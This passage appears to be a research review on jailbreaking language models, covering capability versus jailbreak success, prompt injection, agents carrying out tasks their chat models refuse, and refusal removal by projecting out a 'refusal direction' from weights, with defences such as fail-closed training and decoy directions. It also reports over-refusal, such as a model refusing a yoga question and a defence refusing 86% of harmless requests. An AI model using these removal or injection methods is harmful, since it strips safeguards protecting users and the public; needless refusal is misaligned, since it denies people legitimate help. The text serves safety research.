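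Within a model family, the more capable model can even be easier to jailbreak. With Qwen2.5-72B as the attacker, the fitted curves give a success rate of 69% for Llama-3.1-8B and 85% for the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B. For the same two sizes of Llama 3, the rates are 34% and 58%. The steep fall in success against stronger targets therefore depends heavily on the study's commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. No open-weight target scored above 63% on the exam.

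The researchers used the curve to predict that a human attacker, with an assumed exam score of 89.8%, would become steadily less successful as models improve. People may do better than this forecast because they learn from each success and reuse tricks across requests, which the automated attackers did not do.

Tests from 2026 are consistent with the forecast for only some models. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found no universal jailbreaks in the newest Claude and GPT models at the time, or in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found many in two other models, where expert-guided searches found about ten times as many as random ones. A failed search gives only a minimum for the cost of a successful one.

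### Knowledge and instruction following

IFEval is closer to a measure of instruction following than an exam like MMLU-Pro, because it gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Panfilov and colleagues ran IFEval on the open-weight models but related the target models' vulnerability to MMLU-Pro scores, so their curve is about general capability. Instruction following might have a different effect.

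Their scores do show that a model can get much worse at following instructions while its knowledge and reasoning change little. When they removed refusals, IFEval scores fell by as much as 18 percentage points, but no model's MMLU-Pro score changed by more than four. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 75% to 57% on IFEval and from 63% to 62% on MMLU-Pro.

In the 22 unmodified open-weight models, however, IFEval and MMLU-Pro scores rise together. Their rank correlation is about 0.92, where 1 would mean that both scores put the models in the same order. This makes it hard to tell from these models which ability was responsible for a difference in jailbreak success.

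### Plain requests and disguised ones

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreak success with each ability separately. They put 70 harmful questions to 59 models, both directly and through a range of jailbreaks. The models had up to 5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The table gives rank correlations between a model's ability and the attack success rate, so a positive number means that more capable models were easier to jailbreak. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

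| Attack | General ability (MMLU) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.71* | −0.12 |
| Conversation that escalates gradually | +0.54* | +0.29 |
| Elaborate template with an optimised ending | +0.55* | +0.50* |
| Evolved versions of human-written jailbreaks | +0.36* | +0.32 |
| Meaningless strings found by computer search (three methods) | −0.55 to −0.65* | −0.63 to −0.65* |

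Models with more general ability were better at refusing plain requests and less affected by gibberish, but they were more vulnerable to attacks that work only if the model understands them. Some weak models resisted those attacks only because they couldn't follow them. MobiLlama-0.5B gave harmful answers to 53% of plain requests but to only 1% of requests made through a gradually escalating conversation. The model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks also gave the least relevant replies to them.

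Alibaba's Qwen3 models show the same pattern within one generation. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Plain request | Elaborate template | Escalating conversation | Meaningless string (one method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36% | 41% | 30% | 43% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24% | 60% | 39% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 70% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 96% | 46% | 20% |

Some disguises worked better on the larger models, but the evolved jailbreaks succeeded on 49% of requests to the smallest Qwen3 model and only 10% of requests to the largest.

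The evidence about instruction following is weaker. Only one attack succeeded significantly more often against models with higher IFEval scores, and three succeeded significantly less often. Averaged over all the attacks, the correlation was −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. The IFEval results probably come from fewer models, since correlations of about the same size are significant for MMLU but not for IFEval. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of disguised attacks to better instruction following and reasoning. That is plausible, but their results link this success more clearly to general ability than to instruction following.

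Training can make more capable models less vulnerable to disguised requests. In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that hide a harmful request inside a puzzle, so that the model works out the request while answering. Harmful text then tends to appear only after the first 20 tokens, but safety training mostly affects the opening words. They trained models to stop partway through an answer, check what they were writing and refuse if necessary. The trained models resisted more than 90% of these attacks, and their scores on a maths test improved.

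### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Alignment scores on public leaderboards may not show how hard a model is to misuse, because many of them largely measure general capability, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing*. They combined results from a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation among models as possible. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, after adjusting the benchmarks so that higher always meant safer.

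A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability means that the benchmark mostly measures capability. A low correlation, which Ren and colleagues define as below 40%, means that the benchmark measures something else, though possibly nothing useful. A negative correlation means that models become less safe as they become more capable, as we would expect for misuse if instruction following were the main influence.

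Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 79% and 62% with capability. Both score answers by how much people like them or how highly a model judge rates them, so they come closer to measuring helpfulness than misuse safety. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two measures tracked capability about as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

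Panfilov and colleagues found that human-style jailbreaks succeed less often against more capable models, and they report that the earlier study found the same. A developer could therefore release a larger model and claim better resistance to jailbreaks without having improved its safety training.

### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. If the model obeys, it might send that person's private data to the attacker. Following instructions well is a more obvious weakness here than in a jailbreak, because the attack is an instruction the model should ignore.

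Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, tested eight models on this. Each model had to answer a question from search results in which the researchers had planted a second, harmless question. The prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the results. One of their measures was

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on the user's question}}{\text{accuracy on the user's question} + \text{accuracy on the planted question}}$$

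A model that answered the user's question correctly 60% of the time and the planted one 20% of the time would score 0.75.

Models that followed instructions better were not consistently easier to hijack. Zephyr-7B scored 90.6% on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, and was the least robust of the eight models. Claude 2 had almost the same AlpacaEval score, 91.4%, and was one of the two most robust, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-2-70B had the highest AlpacaEval score but was no more robust than some much smaller models.

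Li and colleagues nevertheless warned that models with a better grasp of context could be more susceptible, because certain planted phrases, such as an instruction to ignore the earlier prompt, worked even on the more robust models. Ma and colleagues repeated the warning in 2026, citing earlier work rather than testing it themselves. The comparison between Zephyr and Claude 2 suggests that following instructions is a different skill from recognising whose instructions to follow. Developers now teach models the second skill by training them to rank instructions by source.

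Prompt injection is still a central problem for systems that act on a user's behalf. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on the security of such systems and found that most defences target injection. No type of defence did well on all four of robustness, coverage, cost and scalability.

### Agents that do what the chatbot refuses

An agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as a browser or a command line, and adjusts its plan to the results. A model may refuse a harmful task in chat but carry it out as an agent. In research on agents built to break into computer systems for testing, Shahriar and colleagues found that the underlying model often refused the same task when asked directly. They attribute the agents' ability to attack systems to the software around the model, which gives it memory, tools and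 a way to divide up the work.

They also cite several studies in which turning a model into an agent made it significantly more vulnerable, and conclude that safety training does not fully carry over to agents. Some of the attacks they reviewed also work on the plain model but are more effective against the agent. About half are possible only against an agent, such as tampering with its memory.

Mismatched generalization is one likely reason. If a model learned to refuse mainly from conversations, its training may not cover a request that arrives as one step in a long series of tool calls. Planning may also hide the harm, because an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks that can each look harmless.

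The size of the gap between agents and chatbots is harder to establish. Shahriar and colleagues describe the tests for agents as fragmented, covering some routes of attack heavily and others little. A fair comparison would give the same model the same harmful goal in both settings, but the agent can also fail because it lacks the skill to finish the task, and a chatbot never has to show that skill.

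### Too many differences at once

A newer model usually follows instructions better, reasons better and has had more safety training than the one it replaces. Some of these changes can make jailbreaks more successful while others make them less so, and comparing the two models measures only the combined effect.

A more capable model can be harder to jailbreak overall even though its better instruction following makes attacks more likely to succeed. Suppose a disguised attack succeeds half the time against an old model. In the new model, better instruction following adds 1 to the log-odds of success and better safety training subtracts 3, so the success rate falls to 12%. With the same safety training but no improvement in instruction following, it would have fallen to 5%, less than half that rate.

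Training can greatly change how often a small model gives harmful answers, even when its size stays the same. MiniCPM-2B gave harmful answers to 19% of plain requests after training on example answers, and to 46% after a further stage of direct preference optimization. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 had an average attack success rate of 29%. Two other models of that size, trained with teachers from the same family on data that included reasoning about safety, had rates of 7% and 2%. Wang and colleagues caution that public models often differ in undisclosed ways even within a family, and describe most of their analysis of causes as observational.

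Panfilov and colleagues faced the same problem with commercial models. They wanted to measure how much computing power each developer used for safety training, but developers don't publish that figure, so the study used the target's exam score as a stand-in for its defences. Reasoning is another possible cause. They cite work in which giving a model more computing power to reason before it answered made attacks less successful. The strong commercial models may therefore have resisted attacks because they were more capable, because their developers trained them harder to refuse, or because they reasoned about the request first.

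### An experiment that would separate the causes

The clearest test would start with one pretrained model and produce four versions. Two would receive extra training in instruction following, and the other two would receive the same amount of neutral training, because further training of almost any kind can weaken refusals. Within each pair, one version would have light refusal training and the other heavy. Before trying to jailbreak the models, the researchers would check that the instruction-following training had raised IFEval scores while leaving MMLU-Pro scores about the same.

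They would then try plain requests, disguised requests, prompt injections and agent tasks on all four versions. The attacker would have to search for jailbreaks separately on each version, since a jailbreak tuned to one might fail on another for incidental reasons. Judges would also need to grade the quality of the answers, because a jailbreak can make answers worse.

Let $A_{IR}$ be the log-odds that an attack succeeds, where $I$ is 1 with extra instruction training and 0 without it, and $R$ is 1 with heavy refusal training and 0 with light. The extra instruction training changes the log-odds by $A_{10} - A_{00}$ under light refusal training and by $A_{11} - A_{01}$ under heavy. If both differences are positive, better instruction following makes the attack easier in either case. If only the first is positive, heavy refusal training can cancel that effect. Both could also be negative, because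 a model that follows instructions better may also follow its developer's safety rules better. Adding reasoning training as a third variable would show whether it changes the result.

One training run for each version would not be enough. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that only 151 of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every one of the twelve models tested. A difference between two single runs could therefore be due to chance in training, especially if the test used only a few jailbreaks.

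*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close to the four-version experiment. It tested a version of Llama-3-8B that can stop after some of its layers and answer early. Both usefulness on ordinary tasks and jailbreak success rose steadily from the earliest stopping point to the full model. The apparent safety of the shallow versions seemed to come from their limited ability, including their ability to follow instructions, rather than from a separate safety mechanism. But stopping early reduces both knowledge and instruction following, so the results can't be used to separate their effects. The strength of the link between usefulness and jailbreak success also varied with the base model, so the four-version experiment would need more than one base model.

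## Can refusal be removed from a model on its own?

Refusal can be removed almost completely from many open-weight models. Researchers can edit a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests but still does most of what it did before, without retraining it or showing it any harmful answers. Practitioners call this refusal removal, or abliteration. Comparing a model before and after the edit isolates the effect of refusal better than comparing different models, although the edited models that Panfilov and colleagues used as attackers did lose some of their instruction following. Researchers still disagree about how models represent refusal internally, whether newer models resist the edit, and whether developers can train refusal to survive it.

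### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged its activations on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average. They call the resulting vector the refusal direction.

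They then tested whether this direction causes refusals. When they added it to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. Gemma-7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. Adding the direction was therefore enough to cause refusals, and the models' usual refusals depended on it. Both results held across five model families with different kinds of safety training.

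Let $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ be the two averages and $h$ the activation for some request. The refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and the edited activation are

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h)$$

$r \cdot h$ measures how far the activation extends along $r$, and the edit subtracts that much of $r$ from the activation. Unlike activation steering, the edit subtracts more from some activations than from others and leaves all of them with no component along $r$.

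Suppose a toy model's activations are just two numbers, averaging (2, 1) on harmless requests and (5, 5) on harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). If a harmful request has the activation (10, 5), its component along $r$ is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Subtracting 10 times $r$, which is (6, 8), leaves (4, −3). This has no component along $r$, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

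The same edit moves both averages to (0.8, −0.6). Removing $r$ always makes the averages for harmful and harmless requests equal, because they differ only along $r$, though individual requests still differ in other ways. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average gives (5, 5), the harmful average. The researchers induced refusals with this kind of addition. In a real model, each activation contains thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves almost all the information in place.

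Anyone who has a model's weights can make the change permanent by editing them. Each part of the model adds its output to a running total, and the activations are that total. If the edit stops every part from adding anything along $r$, the total can't contain anything along $r$. Arditi and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to removing $r$ from the activations while the model runs. The edited copy of an open-weight model can then be saved and shared. Users of a model that runs only on its developer's computers can't do this, because they never get the weights.

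Arditi and colleagues tested some of the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction the developer places before the conversation.

| Edited model | Attack success rate with system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
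| Qwen-72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while the Qwen one is minimal. After its refusal direction was removed, Llama-2 still declined many requests, apparently because it was following those guidelines. Further analysis suggests that the wording of the prompts doesn't explain the whole difference, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general. Either way, this protection is weak in an open-weight model because whoever runs it can leave out the system prompt.

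### One direction, several, or a cone

Later researchers have questioned whether refusal is a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones, infinite families of directions made by mixing a few basic ones in different proportions. Any direction in a cone could control refusal.

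*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concern safety, while others occur when the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, and whenever it increased refusals of harmful requests, it also increased over-refusal. The paper proposes that all 11 kinds share a core, while smaller components specific to each kind affect how the model words its refusal. Removing directions, however, left several components of refusal in place.

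Other evidence suggests that refusal has a simpler structure. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites one study that could steer safety refusals along a single dimension. Another found that one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama-3-8B, while smaller directions, such as one for role-play, adjusted it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because refusal can depend on several directions and still fail when only one is removed. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, accept that refusal involves several features. But when they removed only the average-difference direction from four models, the share of 200 harmful requests that drew harmful answers rose from 2.5% or less to between 60% and 92%. The features seem to work like switches wired in series, where opening any one turns off the lamp. Coalson and Hong call this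 "fail-open" because a partial failure of the safety mechanism leads to compliance.

They also found that six jailbreaks weakened this direction's activation by up to 83%. Jailbreak prompts and edits to the weights may therefore exploit the same weakness, though only the edits require access to the weights.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The model refuses the harmful requests used to calculate $r$ and answers the harmless ones, so the average difference between the two groups could mix a signal for "this is harmful" with a signal for "I should refuse". Gemma's answer about yoga fits this, because adding the direction produced a claim of danger as well as a refusal.

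According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction in the activations for the user's request and a refusal direction in the activations for the formatting that follows it. They showed that these are distinct mechanisms by changing each direction separately. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

A model with its refusals removed might therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, looked for this in an edited one-billion-parameter Llama model. Before the model began to answer, its activations clearly separated 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones. As it wrote, the activations for the harmful requests it was answering drifted towards the harmless group. The model refused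 every harmful request whose activations stayed distinct, but it also refused several whose activations had drifted. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional plot of one small model's activations, so a signal of harm may have persisted in dimensions not shown. *Any-Depth Alignment* found such a signal deep into models' answers.

If harmfulness and refusal are separate in a model, a developer could try to link them through training. *HARC* (2026) reports that training of this kind made two models harder to jailbreak without much change in over-refusal or general ability. Ordinary training on examples of refusals also reduced attack success, but it substantially increased over-refusal, because the model learned to refuse more often without getting better at identifying harmful requests.

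### Are newer models harder to edit?

Safety training has changed since 2024, so a direction that controlled refusal in older models might matter less in newer ones. The developer of a newer removal method had claimed that removing directions works poorly on the latest models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a later model from the same family.

He edited every model with several direction-based methods and with the newer method, which adjusts the weights by optimisation instead of estimating a direction. Each search for an edit had the same budget and the same limit on how much the model's behaviour on harmless requests could change, according to one measure. An automatic judge then counted the refusals among responses to 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. The last two columns of the table show the newer model's refusal rate after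 editing minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model still refused more often.

| Older → newer model | Refusals before editing | Difference after direction-based removal (average) | Difference after optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 |
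| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusal was harder to remove from some newer models than from older ones, but not from all of them. After direction-based removal, the newer models refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than the older ones. After optimisation-based removal, the newer Gemma model refused far less than the older one, while the newer Qwen models refused more.

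Only the OLMo increase clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs under both of Young's assumptions about that variation. When he repeated the searches for the smallest pair, the share of refusals left in each edited model changed by a median of 9.4 points, and in one case by 25.2. The 14-point difference for that pair after optimisation-based removal disappeared. He searched only once for each edit of the larger models, so chance could account for several of the other differences.

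Some of the apparent resistance also comes from newer models refusing more to begin with. The newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than its predecessor before editing and about the same amount afterwards, so its extra refusals were no harder to remove. In the Gemma pair, the entire average increase came from 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled himself. On the other 772 prompts, the newer Gemma model kept 6.8 points fewer refusals than the older one.

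The OLMo result is the best evidence that a newer model can resist direction-based removal. Young suggests that refusal in Olmo-3.1 may be spread over more directions, as another study found in a much smaller OLMo model when its refusals opened in more varied ways, but he didn't test this. The resistance is also limited. Young's most effective edit left Olmo-3.1 refusing 10.8% of the prompts, but an edited copy already published by someone else refused only 0.7%. A high refusal rate after Young's edits is therefore only weak evidence that a model is hard to edit, although a low rate is good evidence that it is easy.

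These numbers measure refusals, not harmful answers. A second automatic judge rated about three-quarters of the larger edited models' non-refusals as harmful. Young did not have people check either judge's ratings.

### Size, training and single domains

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tried one standard form of refusal removal on 24 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to one trillion parameters. They work at Cracken AI, a security company that wants models to help with authorised attacks on computer systems, so they have an interest in making removal work. Their edit targeted refusals about cybersecurity, and they measured its effect there and in other areas.

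A model's size did not predict how much its refusals fell. Overall refusals fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, but did not fall in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters. They fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family.

The type of safety training best predicted how much refusal a model lost. Models trained mainly with direct preference optimization lost a median of about 30 points, while most of those trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lost much less. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, kept more refusals on average than models that use all of them, though the two groups overlapped considerably.

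These patterns can't show that a particular training method makes refusal robust. All six models trained with GRPO came from Alibaba, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effects of everything else Alibaba does. One of the six, Qwen3-8B, was among the most susceptible models in the study.

A model that keeps its refusals after one edit may lose them after another. Both Mistral models in the study kept almost all their refusals, but in Young's tests a closely related model, Mistral Small 3.2, refused 73.6% of harmful prompts before editing and between 4% and 29% afterward, depending on the method. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can remove refusals from the models they call resistant, though those methods remove them in every area at once.

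Their most striking result is that they removed refusals mostly in one area, cybersecurity. On their own test set, the original Kimi K2 refused every harmful request. The edited version refused only 7% of those about cybersecurity, but still refused all requests for explicit content, 88% of those for misinformation and 75% of those about violence.

However, the separation was far from complete. The refusal rate fell to 44% for requests that would violate someone's privacy and to 56% for requests about illegal goods. None of these other areas had more than 32 prompts. The edit was weaker and less selective on public benchmarks, as the table shows.

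| Area, public benchmarks | Kimi K2 refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 88% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 98% | 74% |
| Harassment and bullying | 88% | 74% |
| Chemical and biological | 100% | 88% |
| Copyright | 50% | 40% |
| Illegal activities | 91% | 85% |

Kimi K2 was unusual even in this respect. Across all 24 models, the edit aimed at cybersecurity reduced refusals about misinformation by an average of 22.3 points, more than the 15.5 points for cybercrime. The edited Kimi K2 also complied less often with cybersecurity requests that were less similar to the examples used to make the edit. All these figures come from matching common refusal phrases, which can miss refusals with unusual wording.

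The directions for different areas help explain the partial separation. In five models, Hadetskyi and colleagues measured how similar these directions are, on a scale where 1 means identical. Illegal goods and violence scored 0.94, so an edit aimed at one would probably affect the other. Cybersecurity scored only 0.56 to 0.70 with the other areas. Refusal therefore seems to have a large shared part and smaller parts that depend on the subject.

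### Training refusal to survive

Some safeguards for open-weight models aim to preserve refusals when someone fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. Kuo and colleagues tested two of them against refusal removal and another simple attack, neither of which needs fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the safeguard, model and test. The scoring favored the attacks, because a request counted as a success if any one of many versions of the edit produced a harmful answer.

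Kuo and colleagues think these safeguards rest on the mistaken assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. A pretrained model already contains a good deal of harmful knowledge, so the attacker often only has to stop it from refusing. They propose simulating refusal removal during safety training, which cut attack success by 10% to 20%. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that attacks still succeed between 49% and 68% of the time.

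Coalson and Hong's method goes further and tries to give a model several independent ways to refuse. They find a direction whose removal disables refusal, remove it, and train the model until it refuses harmful requests without it. Then they find the next such direction, remove both, and train again, repeating the process for ten rounds. They also train the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before. They call the result "fail-closed" because refusal should continue when part of the mechanism fails.

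The method worked well in most tests. Removing a refusal direction from four ordinary models gave an average attack success rate of 75%, compared with 2.5% for the fail-closed versions. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions together raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, each round of training removed only the latest direction, so the model could fall back on earlier ones. Removing all ten from that version raised harmful answers to 97%. The model therefore had to learn several refusal directions and also learn to refuse with the earlier ones removed.

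Fail-closed training also protected against ordinary jailbreaks. Across five models, six attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. But the rate was 2.1% with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its activations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Other results count against fail-closed training:

- Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 17% of requests when the researchers found the direction by optimisation instead of averaging.
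- When they supplied the opening of a compliant answer, the same model completed it harmfully at least 83.5% of the time, although most of the other fail-closed models resisted this attack.
- Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmless requests that merely look harmful fell from 72% to 46%.
- They tested no models trained to reason before answering, and such models may represent refusal differently.

It isn't fully clear why the method works, either. In Llama-3-8B, the last five of the ten directions were almost inactive on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures.

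Another approach is to make the refusal direction hard to find. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along it. If $p = r \cdot h$ is a request's position along the direction, they reduce

$$d = \frac{(\text{mean } p_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean } p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{variance of } p_{\text{harmful}} + \text{variance of } p_{\text{harmless}}}$$

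In the toy model, the two averages lie at 7 and 2 along $r$. If both variances are 1, $d$ is 25/2 = 12.5. Training that brought the averages to 1 apart would cut $d$ to 0.5, and an attacker who compared the two groups would learn little about how the model refuses. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests, so it has to refuse in a way that doesn't depend on $r$.

Brugere and colleagues compared their defence with six published ones on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. A model scores well only if it rarely gives harmful answers, answers coherently and directly, rarely refuses harmless requests and keeps its general knowledge. Models with their defence averaged 0.80, and undefended models averaged 0.47. Each of the other six defences scored worse than no defence on at least one model. Some had reduced harm by badly damaging the model. For example, one defended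 version of Llama-3.2-1B almost never gave a harmful answer but refused 86% of harmless requests.

The comparison also suggests caution about results researchers report for their own defences. ReFAT trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. According to Young, the paper that introduced ReFAT reported that it cut attack success from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B. But ReFAT scored lower on average than the undefended models in Brugere and colleagues' tests, and Coalson and Hong left it out of their study because they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. INSEP has had no independent test of this kind, and its comparison did not include fail-closed training.

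A third option is for developers to add a decoy before they release a model. The defence in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a misleading signal on harmful requests, so that an attacker looking for the refusal direction finds and removes the decoy instead. Young reports that this cut the success rate of one attack on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. According to *Fool's Gold*, the rate rose to 65% when the attacker estimated the direction again.

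Even a defence that fully stopped direction-based removal would leave open-weight models exposed to fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data under each of the seven defences, and every version became about as harmful as the undefended model. Their own method had held up well against the other attacks on the same model. They didn't design it to resist fine-tuning, but anyone with the weights can choose whichever attack works.

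### What removal reveals about refusal

How easily refusal can be removed suggests that ordinary safety training leaves a model's ability to give harmful answers largely intact and adds a mechanism that usually stops the model from using it. An edit that contains no harmful information can't teach a model to write malicious code, so a model that can write it after the edit already had the ability. This fits Qi, Panda and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

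Removing one direction can stop a model from refusing even if refusal isn't located in that direction. The direction might carry a judgement that the model forms elsewhere from many features of the request, and the evidence for separate harmfulness signals and subject-specific directions supports this. A model that answers after the edit may still recognise that the request is harmful.

How easily refusal can be removed depends partly on how developers train it. Models given fail-closed training refused almost as reliably with ten of their refusal directions removed. The largest model in those experiments had 14 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the same training would work in a much larger model or in one that reasons at length.

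All these experiments used open-weight models. Leading commercial models may represent refusal in the same way, but outside researchers can't check, and users can't edit the models' weights. For open-weight models, the findings mean that refusal tests on the official release are weak evidence of how the copies people may run will respond. Young found that other people had already published versions with refusals removed for nine of the ten models he studied.

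## How capable is a model once its refusals are bypassed?

A model that has stopped refusing can be almost as capable as before or nearly useless. Early jailbreaks often produced answers of little value, and small models can fail at harmful tasks they readily attempt. But in the broadest recent test, the strongest model lost only about 8% of its score on science questions under an average jailbreak, and about 2% under the jailbreak that best evaded its developer's filters. The chance of harmful assistance depends partly on whether an attempt is good enough to be useful, which tests that only count refusals can't measure.

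### Answers that neither refuse nor help

In 2023, researchers reported getting past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got answers that were mostly empty or incoherent. The 2023 paper had printed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full answers in the new attempt contained nothing anyone could act on.

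They proposed a score that counts both willingness and quality:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model acting as judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. An answer rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing scores 0.5. Empty answers score 0, the same as refusals.

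To check the score, they had people rate 1,361 responses. A simple search for refusal phrases, which many earlier studies relied on, overrated the responses by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, compared with 0.01 for the new score.

They then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B, using 313 harmful requests. Most of the jailbreaks scored poorly. But the best of the 37 answers to each request scored at least 0.95 on average for every model, so an attacker who could try all the jailbreaks and recognise the best answer would have lost little answer quality.

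A low average could mean that the models were still refusing or that their answers were bad. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues sent the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, an open-weight model trained to comply with anything. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. Refusals should have had almost no effect on either experiment, yet in both, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to produce the worst answers. The exceptions included two methods in which a second language model rewrites the request or argues for it.

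### Forbidding harmless questions

Only an expert can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and even an expert can't tell how much better the answer would have been without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models not to answer questions about maths or biology, and fine-tuned others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the model's own refusals. Because strange wording might cause mistakes, they compared the model's jailbroken answers with its answers to similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

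They then jailbroke the models and calculated

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. With a tax of 91%, the highest on that test, it got only about 8% of its answers right.

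Across eight kinds of attack, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Fine-tuning a model to answer again reduced its accuracy only a little, as did filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers, so the model still had the ability after refusal training. How often an attack got past the refusals did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks worked more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%.

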